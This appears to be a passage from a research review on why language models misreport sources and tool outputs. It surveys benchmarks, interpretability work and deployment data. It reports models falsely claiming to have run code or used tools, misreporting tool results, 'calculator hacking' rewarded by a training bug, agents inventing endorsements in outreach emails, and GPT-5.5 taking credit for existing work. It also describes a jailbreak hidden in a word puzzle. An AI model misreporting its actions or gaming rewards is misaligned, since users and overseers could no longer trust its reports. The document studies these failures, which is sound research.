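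This would also help explain why tool failures without an error message lead to more false reports. An empty result is already weak evidence, and if *AbsenceBench* is right, the network may also miss some of it. A sign of a missing source that is obvious to a person reading the transcript may therefore have had little effect on the model, which makes it harder to argue from the transcript alone that the model knew the source was missing.

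Models can misread a tool output even when it shows that something is missing. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tested ten models on pictures of familiar objects with one essential part removed, and the models tended to report the part as present. In one case, a model cropped a picture of an aircraft, and the crop clearly showed that the horizontal stabiliser was missing. The model had this evidence available but misread it, wrongly attributing the missing part to the crop. A strong prior explains the error well, because nearly all aircraft have a horizontal stabiliser and careless crops are common. Extra reasoning helped only a little.

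### Copying from a text in the context

Measuring miscopying requires a source that the model certainly received. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models sections of four clinical guidelines and 222 questions, and instructed them to support each clinical claim with a short, word-for-word quotation. A program then searched for each quotation in the section the model cited. It accepted exact matches and quotations that differed only in formatting or left out words at an ellipsis.

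| Model | Exact matches | All accepted quotations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.5% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 97.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.5% | 94.5% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 61.7% | 78.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.8% | 69.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 55.8% | 66.2% |

Eleven of the 14 models scored at least 94.5%, and the other three were all small models. Some of their failures may be genuine sentences with the wrong section number, since the program searched only the cited section. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the test was favourable, because they had another model, GPT-4o mini, write the questions from the guidelines and so knew the guidelines contained the answers.

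Leading models copy short passages almost perfectly when they have the text. If such a model produces a series of false quotations from a file, failed copying is an unlikely cause. The model probably had no text to copy, and either treated the file as available or quoted from it anyway. The copying rates don't show which.

An accurate quotation can still leave much of a claim unsupported. Claude Opus 5's quotations fully supported only 37.1% of its claims. In one claim, the model recommended low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, but the quotation beside it did not include when to start. Much of the missing support was elsewhere in the sections the model had read, and adding it would raise the share of supported claims to 85.1%.

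### Invented or miscopied web addresses

A false web address in a citation could be an invention or a mistake in copying a long string. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the addresses that ten models and research agents cited when answering research questions. When an address did not work, the researchers looked it up in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, and classed it as hallucinated if the archive had no record of it.

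By this measure, 3.0% of the addresses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 13.3% of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro's research agent were hallucinated, with the other systems in between. Rao and colleagues describe their rates as conservative lower bounds, but that is doubtful, because the method would also count a real page's address as hallucinated if the page had gone offline and the archive had never saved it. The method does, however, miss invented addresses that happen to lead to a page.

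Four OpenAI models with web search produced a total of about 110 dead addresses, none of which the archive had any record of. If the models had taken their addresses from real search results, some of the dead ones should have been pages that had since disappeared. Rao and colleagues therefore suspect that these models composed addresses without relying on what the search returned. They suggest that research agents may instead blend parts of addresses from several retrieved pages, which would be closer to miscopying a source than to inventing one. They could not test either idea because they lacked access to the systems' internal search results, and they did not measure whether quoted text appears on the cited page.

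Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests whether a web address works and let them revise their answers. The share of dead addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This partly supports the LessWrong commenter who expected a systematic check to remove nearly all invented citations. However, the tool gave the models new evidence, which an instruction to check would not do.

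The smaller GPT-5-nano also called the tool, but it kept proposing addresses that the tool had flagged as probably hallucinated. In preliminary tests, 48 of them remained after up to 14 rounds of correction. Given the tool's warnings, a lack of evidence does not explain the failure. Rao and colleagues attribute it to poor tool use, which is plausible because the larger GPT-5.1 corrected nearly all of its dead addresses in the same procedure.

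## Studies of what happens inside the model

Behavioural experiments record a model's input and output, but not the processing in between. A model that reports a balance after an unreadable tool result may have treated the result as usable, or it may have detected the failure and reported a balance anyway. To tell these apart, researchers can examine the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to each prediction. They can also look for patterns of error that a single process would not produce.

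### What would count as a separate process

Any two errors will produce somewhat different activity inside the network, so a difference in activity is little evidence that they are separate kinds of hallucination. A question about a PDF produces different activity from one about a birthday, just as French text produces different activity from English text.

Finding that different components produce the two types of error would be more informative. For example, switching off one group of components might stop a model from inventing quotations but leave it just as likely to invent birthdays. Researchers could also look for a change to the prompt, the training or the activations that fixes one type of error but not the other. This evidence would be much stronger if another change did the reverse, because a change that fixes only one type may just be too weak to fix the harder one.

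### Errors that rewording can fix

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, divide wrong answers by whether the model can be brought to give the right one. When a model gets a question wrong, they ask it again in up to 30 paraphrases that add no hints, using several instructions and ways of picking tokens. If any attempt gives the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion". If every attempt is wrong and none expresses doubt, they call it a "confabulation", which is much narrower than the usual sense. The plainer names *recoverable* and *persistent* avoid confusion with that usual sense. If the model never answers correctly but expresses doubt at least once, they put the question in a third group, which they don't count as hallucinations.

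They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on closed-book trivia and factual questions. The table shows how the wrong answers divided, with and without an extra instruction that allowed the models to answer "I don't know".

| Instructions | Persistent | Recoverable | Doubt expressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| Answer only, plus one allowing "I don't know" | 4% | 64% | 32% |

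Giving the models permission to admit ignorance seems to correct most persistent errors and leave recoverable ones unchanged. Separate processes would produce this pattern, but the labelling rules guarantee part of it. One right answer under any condition permanently classes an error as recoverable, so an extra instruction can't lower the share of recoverable errors. A single expression of doubt also removes a question from the persistent group, so the table does not show how often the models would admit ignorance in ordinary use.

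Kim and colleagues also tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. With answer-only instructions, the seven methods based on uncertainty estimates corrected 29.5% of the recoverable errors they flagged, but only 3.9% of the persistent ones. Methods that supplied outside knowledge did better on persistent errors, correcting about 20%. Because the methods received only the original question, not the paraphrases or labels, Kim and colleagues argue that the gap isn't just a result of how they defined the two kinds of error.

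That is a fair reply, but a single process could still produce the gap. Suppose questions differ only in how likely the model is to get them right on a given attempt. If the chance is 15%, the model will almost certainly get the question right at least once in 30 independent attempts, so the question will count as recoverable. If the chance is 0.1%, the question will usually count as persistent. Almost any correction method will do better on the first question, even though the model handles both the same way.

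The data fit this picture quite well. The median share of paraphrases that produced the right answer was 17% for Gemma and 13% for Llama, so a typical recoverable error is on a question the model usually gets wrong. Some of the successes may also be luck. A model that picked at random from 20 plausible answers would have a 79% chance of being right at least once in 30 independent attempts.

The study did not test source reports, but its definitions can be applied to them. An invented quotation from a file that failed to load would be a persistent error, because rewording the question cannot supply the missing text. An invented birthday would also be a persistent error if the model never learned the real one. When Seuros's fake calculator returned 57, the model reported 15 but gave the true result when asked again, so that error would be recoverable. The distinction between persistent and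 recoverable errors therefore does not match the one between source reports and closed-book answers.

### Right answers that lose to wrong ones

*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* uses a more direct measure of whether the right answer was available. It adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that could begin that answer:

P_mass(c) = Σ P(v | Q), summed over every token v that can begin answer c

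where Q is the question. In one example, the right answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. Its possible first tokens had a total probability of about 50%, but "Saint" had only 24%, "C" 13% and "St" 12%. The token "Mos", which begins a wrong answer, had 31%. A program that always picks the single most probable token therefore chose "Mos", although the right answer had more probability overall.

The study tested models of different sizes on 3,000 short closed-book questions each. It counted a wrong answer as a *commitment failure* if the first tokens of the right answer had a total probability of at least 20%. The table shows these failures for some of the assistant versions, and the share of them in which the model also chose a wrong first token.

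| Model | Wrong answers | Commitment failures | Commitment failures with a wrong first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 2,751 | 16% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2,117 | 32% | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1,908 | 41% | 6.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,559 | 16% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2,018 | 33% | 8.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1,659 | 47% | 10.2% |

The third column overstates how often larger models fail to give answers they hold. In about four fifths of the commitment failures, the first token is correct and the continuation is wrong. For example, if the right answer is Adam Smith and the model writes "Adam Levine", the high probability of "Adam" doesn't show that Smith was ever a serious candidate.

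The last column is safer evidence, and its result is more modest. Between Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, the number of such errors fell slightly, from 178 to 170, but their share rose from 8.8% to 10.2% because other errors fell by a larger proportion.

Training as an assistant seems to matter more than size for how confident a model is in its errors. When an error began with a wrong token, the average probability of that token rose from 0.31 in the smallest Qwen assistant to 0.57 in the largest, but stayed near 0.30 in base models of all sizes.

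This study did not test source reports either, since its questions asked for a short answer from memory or a choice from a list. But the cathedral example suggests how a model could invent a quotation while putting most of its probability on an honest reply. Suppose an admission of failure has a 60% chance, split equally among replies that begin with "I", "Unfortunately" and "The", while a quotation has a 40% chance and always begins with a quotation mark. A program that picks the most probable token will start a quotation, because the quotation mark has a 40% chance and each of the other openings has only 20%. This explanation does not require a separate process for source reports.

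Errors in large assistants are less likely to arise because the right answer's probability is split among several wordings. In the largest assistants, a single wording held at least 99% of that probability on average, even in failures where the first token was wrong. In those failures, the model gave the wrong answer because that answer's first token was more probable than the right answer's.

### Sorting finished text by position

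*A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026) classifies errors by their position in an embedding space. A sentence encoder, separate from the model under test, turns each text into a point on a high-dimensional sphere, where texts with similar wording and subject lie close together. The taxonomy has three types: answers that ignore a supplied document and stay close to the question, answers with content foreign to the topic, and answers with the right subject and vocabulary but a wrong fact. Marín calls the second type "confabulation", again in a narrower sense than usual.

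Only the type that ignores a supplied document comes near source reports. To find it, Marín compares two angles:

SGI = angle(answer, question) / angle(answer, document)

A value below 1 means the answer lies closer to the question than to the document. On 10,000 questions from the HaluEval dataset, the average was 1.18 for answers based on the document and 0.91 for false ones. Given one true and one false answer chosen at random, the measure ranked them correctly about 80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This score, called AUROC, is used in several studies of hallucination.

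However, ChatGPT wrote HaluEval's false answers on instruction, so they are not misreports that arose in normal use. Simple similarity also beat the ratio, with a score of 0.941. When Marín tested similarity on 212 false answers a person made up from memory, it picked out the false answer in only 69% to 78% of pairs, depending on the encoder, compared with 88% to 97% on HaluEval.

Marín's results on fixed formats are more relevant to invented tool output. Similarity-based detection caught 87.8% of false answers in general-knowledge domains, but only 56.9% in domains such as programming, where most of the answer follows a standard template. An invented account balance also follows a template, with only the value wrong, so this kind of detector would probably miss it.

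The method examines only finished text, so it can't show how many processes produce the errors. An honest mistake and a knowing misreport with the same wording would have the same position on the sphere.

### How models recognise names

The clearest account of an internal mechanism behind invention concerns names. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

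They then examined the activations with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that rewrites a long list of activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones, across all four categories. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature was active on the invented player "Wilson Brown" and the nonexistent song "Turquoise Submarine", and another on LeBron James and "Yellow Submarine".

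To test whether the model used these features, they changed them directly:

x_new = x + αd

In 100 questions about unknown names, pushing Gemma 2 2B's activations along the direction of the "unknown" feature made the model decline to answer almost every time. Removing that direction from the model's weights greatly reduced the number of refusals. Pushing along the "known" direction reduced refusals slightly and led the model to invent a date of birth for Wilson Brown. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker effects.

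Anthropic found a related mechanism in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku, which declines to answer by default. Any text laid out as a conversation between a human and an assistant activates a group of "can't answer" features, and an unfamiliar name, such as the invented Michael Batkin, activates them further. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known names and answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "basketball". When researchers artificially activated the features for known names and answers in the Batkin question, the model named an apparently random sport.

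This mechanism can also explain an invented reference. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous paper that he did not write. The features for known names were weakly active, probably because the model recognised Karpathy. This partly suppressed the "can't answer" features, even though recognising his name did not mean the model knew his papers. When researchers strongly inhibited the known-name features, the model eventually declined to answer.

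In the mixture formula, this is an error in estimating the situation, so it supports the difference-of-degree view for invented references. The theory depends on its weights corresponding to something in the network, and for closed-book answers the known-name features are a good candidate.

These experiments on names did not include missing files or failed tools. A familiar article title or a notice that an upload has finished might also suppress the "can't answer" features, even though no text arrived. That would explain why a model invents quotations from a well-known magazine article. But a model might track whether a source is present through a different mechanism.

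This account of the mechanism is also incomplete. Activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make Claude 3.5 Haiku decline the question about Michael Jordan, and the changes that produced interesting effects were generally much larger than the features' normal activity. Ferrando and colleagues likewise made changes about twice as large as the original activations. Such experiments show that a direction can control refusal, but the model may not normally rely on it to the same extent.

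### Copying and recall

A model has to copy words from its context to quote a document, while a closed-book answer has to come from its weights. If the two tasks use different components, researchers could in principle tell which components produced a given answer.

Ferrando and colleagues traced how Gemma 2 recalls facts. Attention heads, the separate units of the attention mechanism, first gather the parts of a name at its last token. Later heads extract a fact, such as the director of a film, and move it to the position where the model is about to answer. These later heads attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Pushing the model's activations along the "unknown" direction reduced that attention even for known names, which helps explain how that direction prevents an answer.

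Copying a quotation would require attention to the words of the document, so Beth Barnes's argument that copying and inventing are quite different operations is plausible. A tool that detected copying could help flag quotations that have no source. It would do much less to settle whether invented quotations are a separate kind of hallucination, because a missing file leaves nothing to copy and both theories therefore predict that copying will be absent. The theories differ on whether the model also registers that the file is missing.

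Misreported tool results are better cases to study, because the model could draw an answer from either its context or its memory. In Seuros's test, 57 was in the context and 15 was in memory. Researchers could examine whether the 57 influenced the model when it wrote "15". If attention to the tool result was weak, the model may have failed to process it. If the result was strongly represented but the model still gave the remembered answer, the error would look more like the commitment failures above. Neither finding would be enough to show an intention to misreport.

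### A calculator that the model did not have

In one study, Claude 3.5 Haiku falsely reported using a tool. The model needed the cosine of 23423, which it can't calculate directly. Its written reasoning claimed that it had used a calculator, but it had none. The researchers drew an *attribution graph*, which estimates how much each internal feature contributed to the next token. They found no sign of a real calculation, and the model appeared to be guessing.

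In another version, the user claimed to have worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model was supposed to find the cosine and multiply it by 5, but it worked backwards from the user's answer and presented 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers suppressed the features for these numbers and for division by 5, the model became less likely to write 0.8. Anthropic describes this as catching the model "in the act" of making up its reasoning.

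These two inventions have different causes inside the model, although they would look much the same to a reader, because in both the model confidently reports a calculation that never took place. One number seems to be a guess, while the other comes from what the user wanted to hear. This difference does not separate source reports from other hallucinations, because a model could also guess a birthday or adapt it to a user's hint.

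The graphs show where the number came from, but they leave out the main point in dispute, which is whether the model represented the fact that it had no calculator. The researchers add that their method is incomplete and might miss a calculation, and a few prompts can't show how common either process is.

### A warning that does not stop the sentence

Another experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku shows that a model can continue despite an internal sign that it should stop. A user hid a dangerous request in a word puzzle. The model solved the puzzle and started to comply, then refused in its next sentence. By the time it had written out what the user was asking for, features for the dangerous request were about 80% as active as when a user asked openly, but the chance that it would switch to refusing at that point was only about 5%.

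The researchers concluded that the model kept going because of pressure to finish a grammatical and consistent sentence. It was more likely to refuse at the start of a new sentence. Forbidding punctuation delayed the refusal, which supports that explanation.

The experiment did not involve a missing source, but it weakens a common inference in arguments about lying, that a model intends to mislead if it represents the truth while stating something false. Suppose researchers found that a model represented "this file is unreadable" while it wrote an invented quotation. That would meet an important condition for a difference in kind, but it would not show that the model had a goal of misleading the user. The model might simply have been continuing the text it had already written, since a false opening such as "The article states" could lead to an invented quotation even if the model still represented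 the failure.

### Internal analyses in system cards

Anthropic's system cards come closest to addressing the question directly, because the company can examine the activations of its own leading models. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a separate case study on the misrepresentation of tool results. For the wider alignment assessment, Anthropic experimented with sparse autoencoder features, attribution graphs and *activation oracles*, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

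A feature or an activation oracle might indicate that the model still represented the true result while it wrote a false one. An attribution graph might show whether the false value came from memory, the user's expectations or a misreading of the result. To establish that a model knowingly misreported a tool's output, researchers would need evidence of both what the model represented and how this affected its reply.

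Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview covers hallucinations about inputs in its honesty assessment. A separate part analyses the model's internals, including in cases where the model covered up wrongdoing, such as having accessed the correct answer to a task. This separation reflects how Anthropic organised its tests. It fits the intuition that inventing an input and hiding an action are different problems, but doesn't by itself show that different processes produce them.

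### What a probe can show

Finding information inside a model does not show that the model used it. If an error message is in the context, the network has to encode its words to process them. A probe that detects the message in the activations may therefore show only that the model processed the text. Detecting the failure at the point where the model writes the false value would be more informative, though even there the information might not affect the output.

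*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* gives an example of this gap. Researchers trained a probe to predict, before a model had written anything, whether it would answer a multiple-choice question correctly. The probe's ranking score was between 0.61 and 0.87 for assistant versions. The researchers used an answer key to teach the probe which patterns went with errors, but the network itself may have no component that uses those patterns as a warning. The models therefore may not have "known" that they were about to make a mistake.

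Ferrando and colleagues report both causal and correlational evidence. Changing their unknown-name feature changed how often the model declined to answer. They also found a feature in Gemma 2B that was more active before wrong answers than before right ones and that responded to text about undisclosed facts. It scored 0.732 as a classifier. This suggests that the feature represents uncertainty, but classification alone does not show that it influences the answer.

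A probe can also learn to detect the wrong feature. In Marín's study, a classifier scored 0.731 at telling true answers from common misconceptions. Marín attributes this to style, since the true answers were longer and more cautious. The classifier used sentence embeddings rather than a model's activations, but a probe for missing sources could have the same problem. If failed tools return shorter results than working ones, the probe might learn to detect short results.

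Anthropic tested how well its own interpretability tools explain model behaviour in *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*. A separate AI agent used the tools' output to judge claims that a feature of the prompt caused a behaviour, and the researchers could check each claim by changing the prompt and sampling the model again. The tools helped in some cases, but in others they missed the relevant information or misled the agent. Anthropic reports that the tools' output almost always described both the feature and the behaviour, which were usually visible in the transcript anyway, but almost never explained how one caused the other.

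The company describes this evaluation as a proxy, because anyone who can sample the model could rerun the changed prompt and get the answer without examining the model's internals. Many misreported tool results can be tested the same way. If an internal analysis suggests that a model ignored a returned value and used one from memory, researchers can change the returned value and see whether the answer changes with it. If it does, the explanation is probably wrong, even if the probe looked convincing.

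## Reports from deployed systems

Experiments with planted faults show how models react when a tool breaks, but not how often models misreport a source in ordinary use. Measuring that requires reading large numbers of real conversations, which usually only the developers can do. Outsiders depend on their own tests, public demonstrations, and errors that somebody happened to catch.

### Code that o3 never ran

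In April 2025 Transluce published a study of more than 1,000 conversations with a pre-release version of o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. The model had no tool for running code but claimed to have run some. In 71 transcripts it claimed to have run code outside ChatGPT, and it made excuses when users challenged its claims.

A claim by o3 to have run code outside ChatGPT would be an unconvincing lie, because anyone who knows that o3 is a program has good reason to doubt it. The same claim would be ordinary from a human programmer, who usually has a computer at hand. The mixture account therefore easily explains the claim as text that continues as if its writer could run code. The 71 transcripts come from tests of an unreleased model, so they do not give a rate for ordinary use.

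One cause Transluce proposes is outcome-based reward in training, which depends on whether the final answer is correct and not on how the model claims to have reached it. Such a reward never penalises a false claim to have run code. If pretending to run code sometimes helps a model reach the right answer, training will reinforce the pretence.

The cause in the context is that the surrounding program deletes the model's reasoning trace before the next turn. If the user then asks how the model got a number, the context contains the number and the model's claim to have computed it, but no record of where it came from. That claim counts as evidence that the model did the computation. This could explain the excuses, but not the first false claim in a conversation, because the program has not deleted anything yet.

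### What OpenAI counts as deception

In the GPT-5 system card of August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that o3 sometimes made false claims about its actions. OpenAI defines deception as a reply that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took. This includes false claims of tool use and confident answers after doubtful reasoning, whether or not the model intended to mislead.

OpenAI measured deception in real traffic by having an automated monitor read the models' reasoning traces. The monitor flagged about 4.8% of o3's replies and 2.1% of replies from GPT-5's reasoning version. On an internal set of conversations, 81% of its flags were correct and it caught 84% of the deceptive cases. If deception is rarer in real traffic than in that set, fewer than 81% of the flags in traffic will be correct, because there are more honest replies to flag by mistake.

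The overall rate of flagged replies combines fairly harmless omissions with invented tool results. In one category, GPT-5 did worse than o3 because it left out citations that its instructions required, but in many of those cases it had no relevant source to cite.

OpenAI trained GPT-5 on tasks it could not complete, such as questions that needed a disabled browsing tool, and rewarded it for admitting this. In a test with broken browsing tools, 61% of o3's replies were deceptive, compared with 11% of GPT-5's. On coding tasks with an obstacle the model could not remove, the rate was 47% for o3 and 17% for GPT-5. These findings fit the theory that models invent results when training does not reward them for admitting failure. But the tests closely resembled the new training tasks, and the two models differ in other ways.

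OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the reasoning versions of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Each row of the table is a different measure, so figures can only be compared within a row.

| What OpenAI tested | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Prompts like those that had led to deception before | 11.8% | 5.4% |
| Browsing tool that always returns an error | 9.4% | 9.1% |
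| Coding tasks designed to be impossible | 17.6% | 25.6% |
| Missing image, strict output format | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Missing image, lenient output format | 34.1% | 54.0% |

In the browsing test, about 9% of replies were deceptive even though the failure was signalled. Under the deployment prompt, the main model in the study by Sethi and colleagues gave no dishonest replies after an error message. The difference in tasks may partly explain this contrast. A model's training contains no balance for a fictional bank account, but it often lets the model produce a plausible answer to a question about the web and present it as if it had looked it up.

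The missing-image test counts any attempt at an answer as a failure. GPT-5.2 did much worse when the prompt demanded a strict format, such as a bare integer, while the format made almost no difference to GPT-5.1. OpenAI attributes this to GPT-5.2 putting the format ahead of declining to answer. The effect of a prompt on false answers therefore depends on the model, so explaining invented answers by "stronger prompting" also requires explaining how training made a model so responsive to the prompt. The comparison is limited because a bare integer makes no explicit claim about an image, and strict prompts may also ask different questions.

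The GPT-5 card's 9% rate for missing images counts only replies classed as deceptive, not all attempts, so it doesn't show that GPT-5.1 was worse than GPT-5. In the coding row, some of GPT-5.2's failures were attempts to write an entire codebase from scratch because the task did not match the files it had. OpenAI calls this arguably benign, since the model was trying to do what the user asked and did not falsely claim success.

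### A bug that rewarded fake searches

A training bug explains much of GPT-5.1's high rate of deceptive behaviour in real traffic. According to an OpenAI account quoted by a forum user called Jayjader, the bug rewarded superficial use of the web tool, so GPT-5.1 learned to do sums with its browsing tool while behaving as if it had searched the web. OpenAI calls this "calculator hacking", and it made up the majority of the model's deceptive behaviour at release.

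This is unusually direct evidence that training can cause false claims about tools. As in the theory of unchecked quotations, training rewarded what looked like research, whether or not it was. Nobody at OpenAI wanted the behaviour, and the model could learn it without a general tendency to deceive.

Calculator hacking also differs from cases where a source is missing. The model called the tool, so its context contained an accurate record of what the tool had done. A lack of evidence cannot explain why the model gave the false impression that it had searched. This gives some support to the view that such misreports are a separate kind of hallucination, though the model may have learned to treat any use of the browser as a search.

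### The same conversations with a new model

Rates from deployed systems show roughly how often models misreport tool outputs and in which settings. The rates usually cannot be used to identify the cause, because context and training change together. A new release brings a newly trained model, and often new instructions, new tools and users with different requests.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, take real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have a newer model write the next reply. Another model grades that reply, with access to the full reasoning trace. After the newer model is released, they grade its real conversations in the same way.

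The table shows some of their results for GPT-5.4, as incidents per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2 in use | GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.2's conversations | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Claiming to work in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |

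False claims about tools roughly tripled, to about one in every 480 replies. Nearly all of the increase already appeared when GPT-5.4 continued the old conversations, so the cause was probably the model's training rather than a change in what users asked for. This comparison doesn't show what training changed, since GPT-5.4 could have been worse at noticing when tools failed, or more likely to report results anyway.

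The method is not accurate enough to settle even the first point. For calculator hacking, its forecast was about 21 times too low. Williams and colleagues found that the largest errors came mostly from differences between the test environment and the product. They also note that unexpected tool failures often cause misbehaviour. If tools failed more often in the test environment than in the product, that could have raised the forecast for false claims about tools, so the close match in that category may be partly luck.

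The sample also leaves out conversations with file attachments, so it would not have included the user with the scanned PDF. It also does not cover business accounts or programs that use the models directly. The grading depends on reasoning traces that show what a model is doing, and Williams and colleagues warn that future models' reasoning may be harder to read.

Models may recognise designed tests as tests, a problem that real conversations avoid. When asked to tell tests from ordinary use, GPT-5.2 classed only 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the transcripts in each group of traditional tests. In 48% of the samples in Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 reasoned about how its work would be graded. Apollo Research could not rule out that the model behaved better in its tests than it would elsewhere. However,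 designed tests concentrate on situations that are likely to go wrong, so their failure rates may be far higher than those in ordinary use.

OpenAI had used an early version of this method before releasing GPT-5.4. In its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the company took the results as a sign that very significant increases in misaligned behaviour were unlikely. That judgement covered many categories together. False claims about tools later tripled, but they were a small part of the total.

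OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the next release, GPT-5.5, had higher rates than GPT-5.4 in some categories of deception and lower rates in others. Fabricated facts seemed to increase, but OpenAI suspects that its removal of personal details from the conversations produced false positives. If the software deletes a name or date that the user supplied, a correct reply that repeats it could look invented. In OpenAI's own coding work, GPT-5.5 acted as though existing work was its own more often than GPT-5.4 did, which is a false report about its actions. Nearly all the misbehaviour in that evaluation was low in severity.

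### Emails from the AI Village

The AI Village is a public project in which AI agents pursue open-ended goals, each with its own computer and access to a shared group chat. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes falsehoods from 16 models that had each run for dozens to hundreds of hours. It reports many falsehoods that served the agents' goals, but no observed case in which an agent's reasoning stated an intention to lie and the agent then lied.

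Over two weeks, four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Most of the emails contained false statements, and only a few dozen arrived because the agents had invented most of the addresses. Some of the emails promoted a tool that checks whether people are eligible for benefits. Heifer International, the only charity that answered, sent two explicit rejections. Claude Sonnet 4.5 inferred from one of them that the charity had reviewed the tool, and it told the other agents that this was "social proof". In later emails, the agents claimed that Heifer had tested the tool, and eventually that it was using it around the world.

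In this case the agents had received the source, but their reports of it grew less accurate over time. Claude Opus 4.1 had both the rejection and the claim of social proof in its memory file, which the program included in every prompt. Tekofsky suggests "doublethink", meaning that the model held two contradictory beliefs without noticing. A simpler explanation, under the mixture account, is that the context contained conflicting evidence and people who write promotional emails are much more likely to mention an endorsement than a rejection.

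A second batch of emails, about a word puzzle, did not start from another agent's false claim. The emails were mostly accurate at first, but after five to ten of them the agents began to invent players and endorsements. When Claude Sonnet 3.7 made up user numbers, its reasoning mentioned only that growth figures would demonstrate the game's relevance. This explains why it included figures, but doesn't show whether it registered that they were false.

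When OpenAI's o3 lacked some information, it would invent a plausible placeholder, such as an account name, and later treat it as real. Tekofsky suspects that when the program condensed o3's memory, it dropped the fact that the placeholder was invented. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes a similar process, in which only the conclusion survives repeated summaries and the next agent accepts it as given. If Tekofsky is right, the immediate cause of the later false report is in the context, which no longer shows that the placeholder was invented. Training may still explain why o3 invented placeholders in the first place, because none of the other agents did so and o3 did it even with a fresh memory.

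A commenter in *It’s really difficult to get AIs to be dishonest or evil* cites Tekofsky's post as evidence that AI falsehoods tend to be self-serving. Selection could produce that impression. Tekofsky chose the examples by hand, partly because they were funny, and a false boast is more memorable than a wrong date. Suppose, hypothetically, that agents make 50 false statements that help them and 50 that don't, and observers notice and report 60% of the first group and 10% of the second. They will report 30 self-serving falsehoods and five others, so 86% of the reported cases will be self-serving although the true share is half.

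The agents' tasks also influence which falsehoods appear, since an email written to promote a product has little room for falsehoods that make the product look worse. Some of the behaviour in the post also doesn't fit the pattern well. Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven truthful emails, and in other tasks it blamed software bugs for its failure to press buttons and then gave up. Blaming a bug excuses the agent, but giving up meant failing the task, so observers could reasonably disagree about whether this was self-serving.

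The selection of striking examples does not fully explain these reports, because most of the roughly 300 emails contained false statements. In another case, o3 reported without checking that a vote on its leadership had gone in its favour, when nine of the 13 votes were against it. But even a real tendency towards self-serving falsehoods would not settle the dispute, because promotional writing in the training text and training that rewards an agent for appearing to succeed would each make flattering inventions likely.

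### A summary printed as a quotation

In April 2026 *The New York Times* quoted Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservative Party, as calling politicians who had switched parties "turncoats". The article attributed the remark to a speech in March, according to Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*. On 1 May the newspaper replaced the quotation with genuine ones from a speech in April. In a note reproduced by Willison (2026), the editors explained that an AI tool had summarised Poilievre's views and presented the summary as a quotation, and they faulted the reporter for not checking what the tool returned.

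Putting quotation marks around a fair summary of a politician's views can make it a false report of what the politician said, even if the wording of the summary does not change. News articles usually present politicians' opinions in direct speech, so a tool that writes in their style is likely to add quotation marks. Readers then cannot tell from the text that the words began as a summary.

The correction came more than two weeks after publication, although the remark was about a prominent politician and had appeared in a national newspaper. Similar errors about less well-known people may never be noticed, so published corrections can't show how common such errors are.

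The explanation for this error depends on what the tool had in its context. If it had the text of a speech and put quotation marks around its own summary, it misreported a source it had received. If it had only news coverage of Poilievre's views, it may have made up a direct quotation because the coverage contained none. If it had retrieved nothing, it produced the quotation from what it learned in training and presented it as if it came from a retrieved source.

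## Tests that can tell the explanations apart

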